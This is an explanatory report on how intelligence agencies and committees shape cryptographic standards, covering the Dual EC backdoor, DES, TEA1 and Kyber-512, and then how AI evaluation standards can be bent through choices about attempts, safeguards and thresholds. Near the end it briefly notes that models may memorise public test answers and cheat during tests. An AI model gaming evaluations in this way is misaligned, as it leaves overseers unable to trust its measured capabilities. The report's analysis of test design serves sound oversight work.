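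Money may have been another reason. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred or default generator in BSAFE, a library of cryptographic software that other companies build into their products. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that RSA "sort of denies this".

RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the company sold more and more of its encryption tools to the government and its suppliers, and that using Dual EC as a default helped it meet certification requirements. That could explain why BSAFE offered Dual EC, but it explains the default less well, because NIST's standard also included three faster generators.

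### What an attack costs

In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested whether the backdoor would work against real software. They didn't know the secret number behind the official points, so they replaced Q in four software libraries with one they had made. They then recorded encrypted connections and tried to break them.

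| Library | What affected the difficulty | Longest time on a 16-processor cluster |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C and C++ | Sends more than 30 consecutive bytes of output unencrypted | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Sends only 28 bytes, so the attacker must guess 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Windows SChannel | Alters or withholds some of the output | 63 minutes with several connections, 183 with one |
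| OpenSSL, after a repair | Mixes in the time, a counter and a process number | About 1 second if the attacker knows the counter and process number, 83 minutes or more if not |

For the first three libraries, the electricity for one attack cost at most about a dollar, and the attacker only had to eavesdrop. The measurements also showed that the difficulty of an attack depended heavily on details outside the standard, such as the order in which a program asks for random numbers.

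The OpenSSL repair was necessary because a bug had stopped OpenSSL's version of Dual EC from running at all. Laboratories had certified that version despite the bug.

It is unclear how many people the backdoor exposed. Checkoway and colleagues scanned eight million web servers and found only 386 with the distinctive marking of BSAFE for Java. This suggests that few public web servers used the library, but the scan couldn't count servers that used it without the marking or on other channels.

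They also found code in BSAFE for Java that would have made the attack much faster. The code supported Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that makes each side send more random data unencrypted. For a library that normally sends 28 bytes, Extended Random would cut the number of guesses an attacker needs by a factor of about 65,000. Margaret Salter, an NSA employee, had co-written the 2008 proposal, and the Defense Department had asked for it. The body that maintains TLS never adopted it. The code was switched off in the version the researchers examined, and they had no evidence that RSA ever shipped it switched on.

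### Disclosure and withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a $250-million-a-year programme whose aims included influencing "policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The *Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness found in 2007. The *Times* also reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, privately calling this "a challenge in finesse".

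Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Green, 2013) notes that RSA gave its customers the same advice on 19 September. NIST removed the algorithm from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and was still completing that revision in early 2015. NIST and RSA acted only after a leak from inside the NSA, although the mathematics had hardly changed since Shumow and Ferguson gave their public warning.

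### The Juniper intrusion

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that someone had added unauthorised code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Organisations use these devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between their sites. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2016) found that the intruders had changed one of Dual EC's two points. The change allowed someone to decrypt VPN traffic just by listening to it.

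The trade magazine CIO reported that Juniper's repair restored the point Q to the value it had before version 6.3.0r12 of the software. The intruders had presumably made a new Q from a secret number they knew. The encryption kept working normally, so customers had no reason to notice. Juniper declined to explain how the intruders got in.

The Juniper incident undermines the argument that a government backdoor does little harm if only one government can use it. The intruders didn't have to steal the NSA's secret, because they could put their own in Juniper's product. Felten had already rejected the argument in NIST's review, on the grounds that the suspected backdoor also left users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services.

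### Which steps failed

In 2014, NIST's advisory committee recruited seven outside reviewers, including cryptographers Ron Rivest of MIT and Bart Preneel of KU Leuven, as well as Steven Lipner of Microsoft and Ellen Richey of Visa. Each wrote a separate report because federal law didn't allow them to issue a joint one.

NIST depended on the NSA partly because it had no expert on elliptic curves. Kelsey wrote in a draft of the X9 text that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". NIST's staff concentrated on the generators they understood. The law also required NIST to consult the NSA. Felten concludes that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment".

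The private committee, X9, made this worse. It charges for its documents, so few outsiders read the drafts. Felten observes that such committees tend to accept a proposal from one determined member if it seems harmless. NIST then used much of X9's text in its own standard without re-examining it.

The reviewers also rejected the NSA's main argument, that existing devices already used its points. Preneel pointed out that two devices can communicate even if they use different random-number generators, so NIST could have recommended new points and still certified the old devices. Felten suggested that NIST could have generated the new points at a public ceremony, which would have removed both the backdoor and the suspicion.

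Repeated warnings had little effect because NIST kept poor records. It handled comments informally and didn't consistently log what it had decided or why. Its online collection of public comments on the standard omits both papers on the bias, according to Bernstein and colleagues.

One NIST employee told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have answered the second question in 2005 from the mathematics alone, without evidence about anyone's motives.

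### How strong the case against the NSA is

The mathematics and the experiments prove that whoever generated the points could have kept a working key, but not that the NSA did so. Nobody has published the secret number for the official points, and without it outsiders can't demonstrate the backdoor in the standard as NIST issued it.

Based on the documents and reporting, the NSA very likely acted deliberately. It supplied the points, stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to make them, and ran a secret programme to influence standards. Rivest thought the standard "almost certainly" contained a backdoor for the NSA, and Felten called it "highly likely". Lipner, however, saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the algorithm, and noted that as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed Snowden's allegations. Several of the reviewers had seen few original documents,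 and nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting.

The NSA's account comes mainly from Richard George, technical director of its defensive branch until 2011. In a talk in May 2014, he said the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. He also said that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover the output in practice, and that nobody had done so. Checkoway and colleagues had posted that demonstration a month earlier. George's account is also hard to reconcile with the RSA contract, if Reuters described it correctly, because an agency that expected no other users would have had little reason to pay a company to use it.

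According to Bernstein and colleagues, the NSA had made no public comment by mid-2015 on the contract, the instruction to Johnson or the certification rule. NIST's director wrote that NIST "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". The reviewers found nothing to contradict him, although Preneel considered NIST negligent and thought he had too little information to rule out complicity. Kelsey came closest to an official acknowledgement when he wrote that some of NIST's planned reforms might hinder further "attacks on us like the one in SP 800-90", but that on their own they were mostly not enough to stop another Dual EC. In the same slides, he wrote that the NSA "is alleged" to have created the backdoor.

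## What other cryptographic standards show about secrecy and openness

Secret influence by an intelligence agency can do some good as well as the harm seen in Dual EC. The NSA secretly helped shape an older American standard, making it stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

### DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher, a method of scrambling messages with a secret key. An IBM team developed it around 1974, and NIST's predecessor adopted it in 1977. NIST says it filled a critical need for the financial industry, which made it an industry standard in 1981. The NSA had advised IBM on the design, and two features of the design made outsiders suspicious.

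One was the length of the key. An attacker can try every possible key, and each bit removed halves the number of keys to try. According to the NSA's declassified history of the period, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key.

The other was the S-boxes, eight tables that replace each group of six bits with four bits. The standard listed the numbers in the tables but didn't explain them, so critics wondered whether the NSA had planted a weakness. *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* (Bernstein, 2022) quotes IBM as saying "The NSA did not dictate a single wire!" and the NSA's director as calling the accusation "totally false" in 1979. According to the agency's own history, it worked closely with IBM on the S-boxes, so IBM's denial was at least misleading.

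In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers like DES. The attacker gets the victim to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. If flipping one input bit of an S-box, one of the substitution tables in DES, usually changed the output in the same way, the encrypted messages would show a pattern that made some keys more likely than others. The DES tables suppressed such patterns much better than random tables would have.

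DES's resistance to differential cryptanalysis was deliberate. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, told them his team had known of the method in 1974. Coppersmith writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the attack needs more than 10¹⁵ bytes (a thousand terabytes) of messages chosen by the attacker. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, citing the journalist Steven Levy, says the NSA had asked IBM to keep the method secret. Coppersmith explained the secrecy by saying that the method also worked against many other ciphers.

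Hiding the logic of the S-boxes was therefore justified, since publishing it would have revealed the attack. But for 13 years outsiders had no way to tell whether the secret was a harmful one. The real weakness of DES turned out to be its short key length, which was public. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

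### TEA1

Unlike buyers of DES, buyers of TETRA, a radio standard from the European telecommunications body ETSI, did not always know how long the key was. Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that police forces, armies and operators of critical infrastructure used TETRA for 25 years. ETSI kept one of TETRA's ciphers, TEA1, secret. According to the website Crypto Museum, only other members of ETSI's own expert group evaluated the cipher before it became a standard.

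In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue published the first outside analysis after reconstructing the algorithm from radio equipment. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. The researchers broke it in a minute on an ordinary laptop. At that speed, searching every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years. ETSI played down the findings. The researchers then broke TEA1 on a 1998 laptop, as Crypto Museum also records.

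One of the developers said the reduction was needed to get permission to export the cipher, and that it was plain to anyone who read the specification. That may be true, but few people could read it. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that an openly 32-bit key would have satisfied the export rules just as well. Some governments apparently knew about the weakness anyway, so the secrecy mainly kept it from the people who depended on the radios. Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023) mentions a leaked American cable from 2006, about Italian radios bound for Iran, that described the encryption as "less than 40-bits".

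### AES

In 1997, NIST began an open competition to replace DES. Cryptographers from around the world submitted designs and tried to break each other's. NIST accepted 15 candidates, narrowed them to five, and in 2000 chose a Belgian design, which it published in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

NIST still uses this model for some standards. It asks for comments on the criteria before inviting entries, holds a conference in each round, and then publishes a report explaining which candidates go forward. The winners give up their patent claims on the design, so anyone can use it without paying.

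A designer who wants to hide a flaw in a competition entry has to get it past rivals who would gain from finding it. The organiser is under less pressure, because it writes the criteria and picks the winner. Competitions are also slow and expensive. NIST reserves them mainly for when experts don't yet agree on the best approach and the candidates need a lot of new analysis.

AES has done very well. It is the preferred cipher for Wi-Fi, and TLS 1.2 requires software to support it. The NSA approved AES for Top Secret information, and would hardly have done so if it thought a foreign agency could break the cipher.

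### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two ciphers of its own, Simon and Speck, in 2013, and anyone could study them. They were meant for small devices such as light bulbs and door locks. An NSA delegate proposed them to ISO in October 2014. *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (2016), a report by an attendee of the committee's Tampa meeting, describes heated debate and substantial disagreement.

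The ciphers' origin was a large part of the problem. Reuters interviewed a dozen current and former delegates in 2017 for a story that iTnews ran as *NSA backs down in encryption row*. Some distrusted the American delegation because it included NSA officials and because of Edward Snowden's disclosures. ISO rejected both ciphers in April 2018 after three and a half years of deliberation, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck*.

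In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, Schneier (2018) doubted that the ciphers had backdoors. If he was right, ISO turned down two efficient designs partly because Dual EC had damaged the NSA's reputation. The delegates still had good grounds for caution. DES had shown that the NSA could be more than a decade ahead of academic researchers, so a few years of public analysis without a break was less reassuring for an NSA cipher than for another designer's. Tech Monitor also reports that delegates complained the NSA "refused to provide the standard level of technical information to proceed", which is a fair reason to reject any designer's cipher.

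### NIST's new rules and checkable constants

In March 2016, after the outside review of Dual EC, NIST published NISTIR 7977, new rules for its cryptographic work. The rules are meant to make the NSA's contributions visible while still allowing the agency to take part. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month.

| Rule | What it guards against | What it leaves exposed |
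|---|---|---|
| NIST names a standard's authors and credits any agency that designed an algorithm | Readers not knowing that the NSA was involved | The law keeps some NSA employees' names secret |
| A new algorithm comes with its design rationale and the origin of its constants | Numbers that nobody has explained | Outsiders may be unable to verify the explanation |
| NIST posts and answers public comments, and gives reasons for substantive changes | Warnings that disappear into a file | The public may see only a summary of restricted information, if that |
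| New federal standards get at least 90 days of public comment; "special publications" get at least 30 | Changes that outsiders have no time to study | Dual EC was in a special publication, so it would have had the shorter minimum |

Under these rules, NIST would have had to say where Dual EC's points came from. The NSA's answer was that the method was classified. That might technically have counted as a description of the points' origin, but publishing it would have alarmed cryptographers. NIST concedes that following the process is "necessary but insufficient".

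A stricter practice is to derive constants through a calculation that anyone can repeat. The designer starts from a number with no plausible hidden purpose, such as the first digits of pi, runs it through a one-way function and publishes each step. This would have closed the suspected backdoor in Dual EC.

The practice is weaker against a designer who knows of a flaw that affects, say, one constant in a million. That designer could secretly try a million starting numbers, with about a 63% chance of finding at least one flawed constant, and publish only the recipe that led to it. Agreeing on the recipe in advance makes this harder.

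Random-looking constants can be weaker than carefully chosen ones. If IBM had filled the S-boxes with digits of pi, nobody would have suspected the NSA of tampering with them, but DES would have been much easier to break by differential cryptanalysis. When constants are carefully chosen, outsiders need to know the reasons for the choice, and IBM and the NSA withheld those reasons.

### The post-quantum contest and its hidden records

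The biggest test of the new rules has been post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that browsers and servers have long used to agree on a key. NIST announced a public search for replacements in 2016 and collected submissions in 2017. It chose Kyber for agreeing on keys and published the standard as ML-KEM in August 2024. Kyber's security relies on mathematical structures called lattices.

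In March 2022, Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had helped design a competing submission called NTRU Prime, asked for NIST's records on the NSA's role. He sued for them that August and explained his reasons in *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022). A second lawsuit followed in 2023.

His summary of the results, *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, lists eleven NSA employees on the project team's email address, more than NIST had. The records also show that the two agencies met privately about the project. An NSA employee sent NIST the sentence "In a technical sense, the security is never better than Kyber" about NewHope, a rival to Kyber. NIST used nearly the same words in its official explanation for dropping NewHope. It had publicly described the NSA's input as "minor editorial feedback".

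Bernstein's conclusion that the team was "mostly NSA" is probably an overstatement, since people can receive a team's email without making its decisions. The meetings are not surprising, because NIST had said in NISTIR 7977 that it would hold them regularly. The sentence about NewHope is more troubling. NIST had promised to acknowledge contributions that significantly affect a "standard or guideline", but a report on why a candidate lost is arguably neither. The NSA could therefore influence the choice of a winner without acknowledgment, and NIST would still have kept its promise as written. The summary does not prove that the sentence decided the outcome or that Kyber has a hidden weakness.

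### The argument over Kyber-512

Bernstein also disputed NIST's estimate of the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version. NIST wanted it to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which NIST estimated would take 2¹⁴³ elementary operations to break. Kyber's designers estimated that the best attack known in 2020 would take 2¹⁵¹ operations, only 256 times more, and acknowledged a lot of uncertainty. But their figure left out the work of fetching data from memory, and the attack needs a huge amount of memory.

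NIST argued in 2022 that the extra work of accessing memory during an attack made Kyber-512 safe. Bernstein (2022) quoted this position in a reply, *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, and asked NIST to justify it. NIST relied partly on an estimate, which it attributed to the NTRU Prime team, that memory access added about 40 bits of security, making an attack about a trillion times harder.

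Bernstein's *Kyber security level?* (October 2023) accused NIST of a calculation error. He wrote that his team's 40 bits measured the gap between the number of times the attack repeats its main step and the total work including memory. For Kyber-512, the corresponding figures were 2¹¹⁸ repetitions and 2¹⁵⁴ for total work. He said NIST had in effect added the 40 bits to 151, which already counted much more than repetitions, and got 191 instead of about 154. He recommended dropping Kyber-512.

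Ray Perlner answered for NIST nine days after that message. He wrote that the figures 151 and 154 were not comparable because the 151 includes several refinements that the 154 leaves out, such as accounting for how often the attack has to run its most demanding step. Running that step more often also means fetching more data, so adding the refinements to the 154 would make it significantly larger.

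The disagreement is over what accounts for the gap between 2¹¹⁸ and 2¹⁵¹. If it is mostly extra repetitions, each one needs its own memory access, so the estimates for calculation and memory access should be multiplied. If it is mostly extra calculation within each repetition, the work of memory access stays the same, and the two estimates should be added.

The cryptographer Christopher Peikert sided with NIST. John Mattsson of Ericsson thought the question didn't matter in practice, because nobody could build the memory the attack needs, and he wanted Kyber-512 for its small messages. In its reply, NIST explained convincingly why the two numbers can't be compared directly, but admitted that it had not done the full analysis and that the 40-bit figure was one of several imperfect estimates, so the exact margin remains uncertain. NIST kept Kyber-512 in the standard, but the public at least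 got to see both sides' numbers.

### Using the new algorithm alone

Uncertainty about ML-KEM is less dangerous if a connection also uses an older method. In a hybrid, the browser and server combine an ML-KEM exchange with an elliptic-curve one, and an eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, published a standards-track specification for this in August 2026, Kwiatkowski and Stebila's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (2026). Companies were already using hybrids by then. Mattsson (2025) cited measurements by the internet company Cloudflare that put ML-KEM adoption at about 50%, nearly all of it in hybrids.

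The dispute has been over a second document, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which specifies how to use ML-KEM alone. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Lee (2026) objected to the NSA's participation and argued that dropping the older method saves only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond. Dukhovni (2026) replied on the same mailing list that the document only gives a stable specification to people who have already decided to use ML-KEM alone. Some purchasing rules, including the NSA's for national security systems, require the use of ML-KEM alone.

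After the first consultation, in November 2025, the working group's chairs sent the draft back and asked for text on the reasons to prefer hybrids (*WG Last Call*, 2025). In July 2026, after a third consultation, they declared "rough consensus", which in the IETF is a judgement by the chairs, not a vote. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that they estimated support among established participants and proven experts at "roughly 7/10". When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to release further analysis. Bernstein had already appealed several times without stopping the draft.

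By October the document was waiting for final editing before publication. Its label means that the IETF has made no statement about whether the method is suitable. The document also cites the research on attacking Dual EC, because in ML-KEM one side of the connection recovers the exact random numbers that the other side used. If those numbers came from a backdoored generator, they could help reveal its state.

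The IETF's procedure is about as open as standards work gets. Anyone can read the messages from both sides, so critics could see who wanted the standalone version and argue with them. But outsiders still can't check how the chairs reached a decision from those messages.

### The NSA and AI research on encryption

In December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026) added in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. It was unclear whether all three companies had paused. On 8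 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed these accounts.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said that there was no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they didn't name the weakened algorithms.

As with DES in 1974, a few insiders know of an attack that the public doesn't. The case for secrecy is stronger this time, because attackers could use the details before organisations have replaced the vulnerable encryption, which the NSA has publicly urged them to do quickly. But outsiders have to take it on trust that ML-KEM is safe, and one of the agencies that know about the weaknesses also intercepts communications. The discovery also affects the IETF's argument, because if the weakness turned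 out to be in elliptic curves, a hybrid would be relying on ML-KEM alone, although keeping the older half would still add very little overhead.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders could recalculate NIST's estimate for Kyber-512, but they have no comparable way to check why the government held back a model.

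## How an AI evaluation standard can be bent

Outsiders would need to know how a government tested a model, and who designed the test, to judge whether the government was right to hold the model back. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves, and it involves many choices with no single right answer. Whoever makes those choices can make a model look safer or more dangerous without reporting a false number.

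Suppose a standards body wants to test whether models can help people break into computer networks. It has at least six things to settle.

| What the standard must fix | A choice that makes a model look safer | A choice that makes it look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Only break-ins that the model completes alone | Any break-in that a person completes with its help |
| Which version to test | The product on sale, which refuses harmful requests | The same model without its safeguards |
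| Tools and effort | A plain chat window and one afternoon | Hacking software and weeks of expert work |
| Number of attempts | One per task | 100 per task, where one success is enough |
| What score counts as dangerous | Matching a professional hacker | Helping a beginner more than a search engine does |
| Who sees the results | The developer and one agency, so bad results stay private | Everyone, so one bad result can make headlines |

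A developer usually gains from the choices in the middle column. A rival company, an official who wants more control over AI, or a firm that charges for testing by the hour might prefer those in the right column.

Both sets of choices can be justified, which makes bias hard to prove. Testing the product on sale shows what ordinary customers can do with it. Testing the model without safeguards shows what someone could do after stealing it or finding a way around the safeguards. The second test matters more for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that sells access to a closed model therefore has both a sound safety argument and a commercial motive for demanding that its open-weight rivals face the harsher test.

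CAISI often uses the harsher version. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In slides for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. CAISI has built a system that searches for stronger attacks and measures the effort needed to exploit each model. Requiring testers to report their effort makes it easier to detect when they made little.

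### How the number of attempts changes the score

Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next, the chance that it fails k times in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.98ᵏ

The model scores 2% with one attempt, 18% with ten, and 87% with 100. If the standard treats 50% as dangerous, the model passes with 34 attempts and fails with 35. A committee that sets the threshold but lets the tester choose the number of attempts therefore lets the tester decide whether this model passes.

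The number of attempts a test should give a model depends on the harm being tested. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and can easily have the model try again, so 100 attempts may be realistic unless the failures alert the victim. Someone who gets 100 different answers to a question about dangerous chemistry may have no easy way to tell which is correct, so a score based on one attempt may be closer to the real risk.

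The attempts also may not be independent. The 2% could be an average over 100 tasks, two of which the model always completes and 98 of which it never does. It would then still score 2% after 100 attempts at each task. The standard would have to require results for each task to distinguish this model from the first one.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no harmful answers in 300 independent tests. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Testers usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but it can't claim a much lower rate. A service that answers a million requests a day could still give nearly 10,000 harmful answers.

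Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a quick estimate of this limit. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 answers, a developer needs about 300,000 clean tests. That is practical if a computer can grade the answers, but hardly possible if experts have to read them.

The developer's statement would also be true if the developer had run many sets of 300 tests and reported only the best one. A model that fails 1% of the time has roughly an even chance of passing every test in at least one of 14 sets. A standard can prevent this by requiring developers to report every set they run.

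In both examples, running fewer tests makes the developer look better. It also saves money for a regulator with a small budget, so a low number of required tests is not good evidence of capture by itself.

### Why committees prefer procedures

A company can comply with EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001 even if no one has agreed on numbers like these. Both are process standards, which require an organisation to have procedures, such as a plan for testing its systems. Outcome standards set a result the product must achieve. EU law sets such a result for boats, for example, by limiting their noise in decibels.

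JTC 21's preference for process dates from its early days. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on spring 2022 interviews with seven people, five of whom took part in JTC 21. Ansgar Koene, who led JTC 21's working group on conformity assessment, said members "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define society's norms. Instead, they write procedures that help public authorities check whether a system meets limits those authorities have set.

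James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The shortlist could contain equal numbers of men and women, or it could match the ratio of men to women who applied. No British or EU law specified which, but a programmer has to choose. Davenport thought it unreasonable for policymakers to expect a committee to settle a question they had not settled themselves.

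David Filip, who worked on standards for Huawei, pointed out that a committee can work out how to reduce deaths from machinery, but not how much privacy workers should give up to prevent an injury. A committee also has to define a quality such as robustness, and then agree how to measure it, before a minimum level makes sense.

Besides these principled reasons, process standards suit committees for practical ones. Members who can't agree on a number may still agree that each company should choose and document its own. Companies that want to keep control of the number have good reason to support this compromise.

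Committees can bend outcome standards too, but outsiders can check the result. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC told Galvagna about a European standard for lifts, written mainly by representatives of five large manufacturers. The representatives chose a colour contrast for the button panels that was too low for people with poor eyesight, and the European Commission declined to cite the standard. Giovannini also worked on an international standard for household appliances, where industry members wanted to keep existing limits on surface temperature. ANEC had evidence from burns hospital specialists that the permitted temperatures were unsafe, and Giovannini suspected that safer materials would have cost more.

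Giovannini represented one side in both disputes, but each dispute was about a specific number that others could check against the evidence. If the lift standard had only required manufacturers to have a procedure for choosing the contrast, the Commission would have found it much harder to show that the standard was inadequate.

Galvagna suggested that the EU consider setting up a benchmarking institute to decide the questions that JTC 21 avoids. The institute would give guidance on how to measure risks to fundamental rights and what level of risk is acceptable. A public institute could include more legal and policy experts than a standards committee and be under stronger democratic control. The European Parliament's industry committee had proposed a similar body, either independent or part of the AI Act's advisory board. The final Act only asks the Commission to encourage the development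 of benchmarks.

NIST has also favoured methods over pass marks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations, in place of "one-size-fits-all tests". That makes sense for AI systems with different uses, but it leaves each company to make the six choices in the table above. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft, on measuring "uplift", or how much more people can do with AI than without it. NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027.

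A benchmarking institute would move these choices from companies to officials. That creates a different risk, because the officials' political superiors may care about the results. CAISI is the nearest American equivalent of such an institute.

### How CAISI's mission changed

The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025. By March 2026, NIST listed the centre's five focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list still included security, but not safety. A centre that promotes American AI abroad also has a conflict of interest when it compares American models with foreign ones.

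NIST had also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that support its work. The renamed NIST AI Consortium had more than 290 members in March, and NIST was planning a "re-envisioned" version.

By late October 2026 CAISI had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

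The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. If NIST makes these changes, a company could follow the framework closely without checking whether its chatbot spreads false information.

Supporters of the revision can argue that the previous administration put its own political priorities into the framework, and that an elected government may openly remove them. That is a fair point about the government's own guidance, but the change would also carry over into any state law that, like Colorado's 2024 act, ties a legal defence to the latest version.

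### The agreements and the missing results

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with five developers. The agreements let it try to break through a model's safeguards and share the results confidentially with the developer. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

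The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head in April, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics worry that this could politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more attention and money.

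Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern would justify withholding some details, but it is a weaker reason for withholding every result. Later that month, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because open findings help other researchers.

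The centre has continued to publish some research, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's output includes assessments, published after the pause, of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The list shows no separate assessment of an American model since June.

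The published assessments may all be accurate and still give a misleading picture, because readers can learn what the US government found wrong with Chinese models but not what it found in its recent tests of unreleased American ones. Since the Chinese models are open-weight, outsiders can at least download them and repeat any tests that CAISI describes in enough detail.

The best-documented criticism of CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models is that they leave out censorship and propaganda. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the latest evaluations no longer included findings on either. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study both and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for them.

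Officials changed the centre's priorities, but the stronger evidence of political redirection is that they also tried to remove certain harms from NIST's guidance and restricted which findings the public could read. None of these accounts alleges that officials altered a test result, and Transformer's sources say CAISI's staff continued testing and research much as before.

### Unpublished questions

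In July 2026 a different part of NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. It began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). None tests for dangerous capabilities, but the same approach could work for that.

AITE keeps its data unpublished because models can learn the answers to public tests during training. A model that can solve 60% of the questions on a test will score 68% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. Models may also cheat during a test, as NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* has described.

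Outside organisations supply the test data, and developers submit models. In the programme's early stages, NIST chooses the data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add and by their likely impact. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty and to take models in the order they arrive. It warns in its *FAQs* that results on a few tasks may not carry over to others.

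Private companies are writing tests for CAISI as well. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Specialist companies may write better questions than officials could, but they also influence which harms the government measures.

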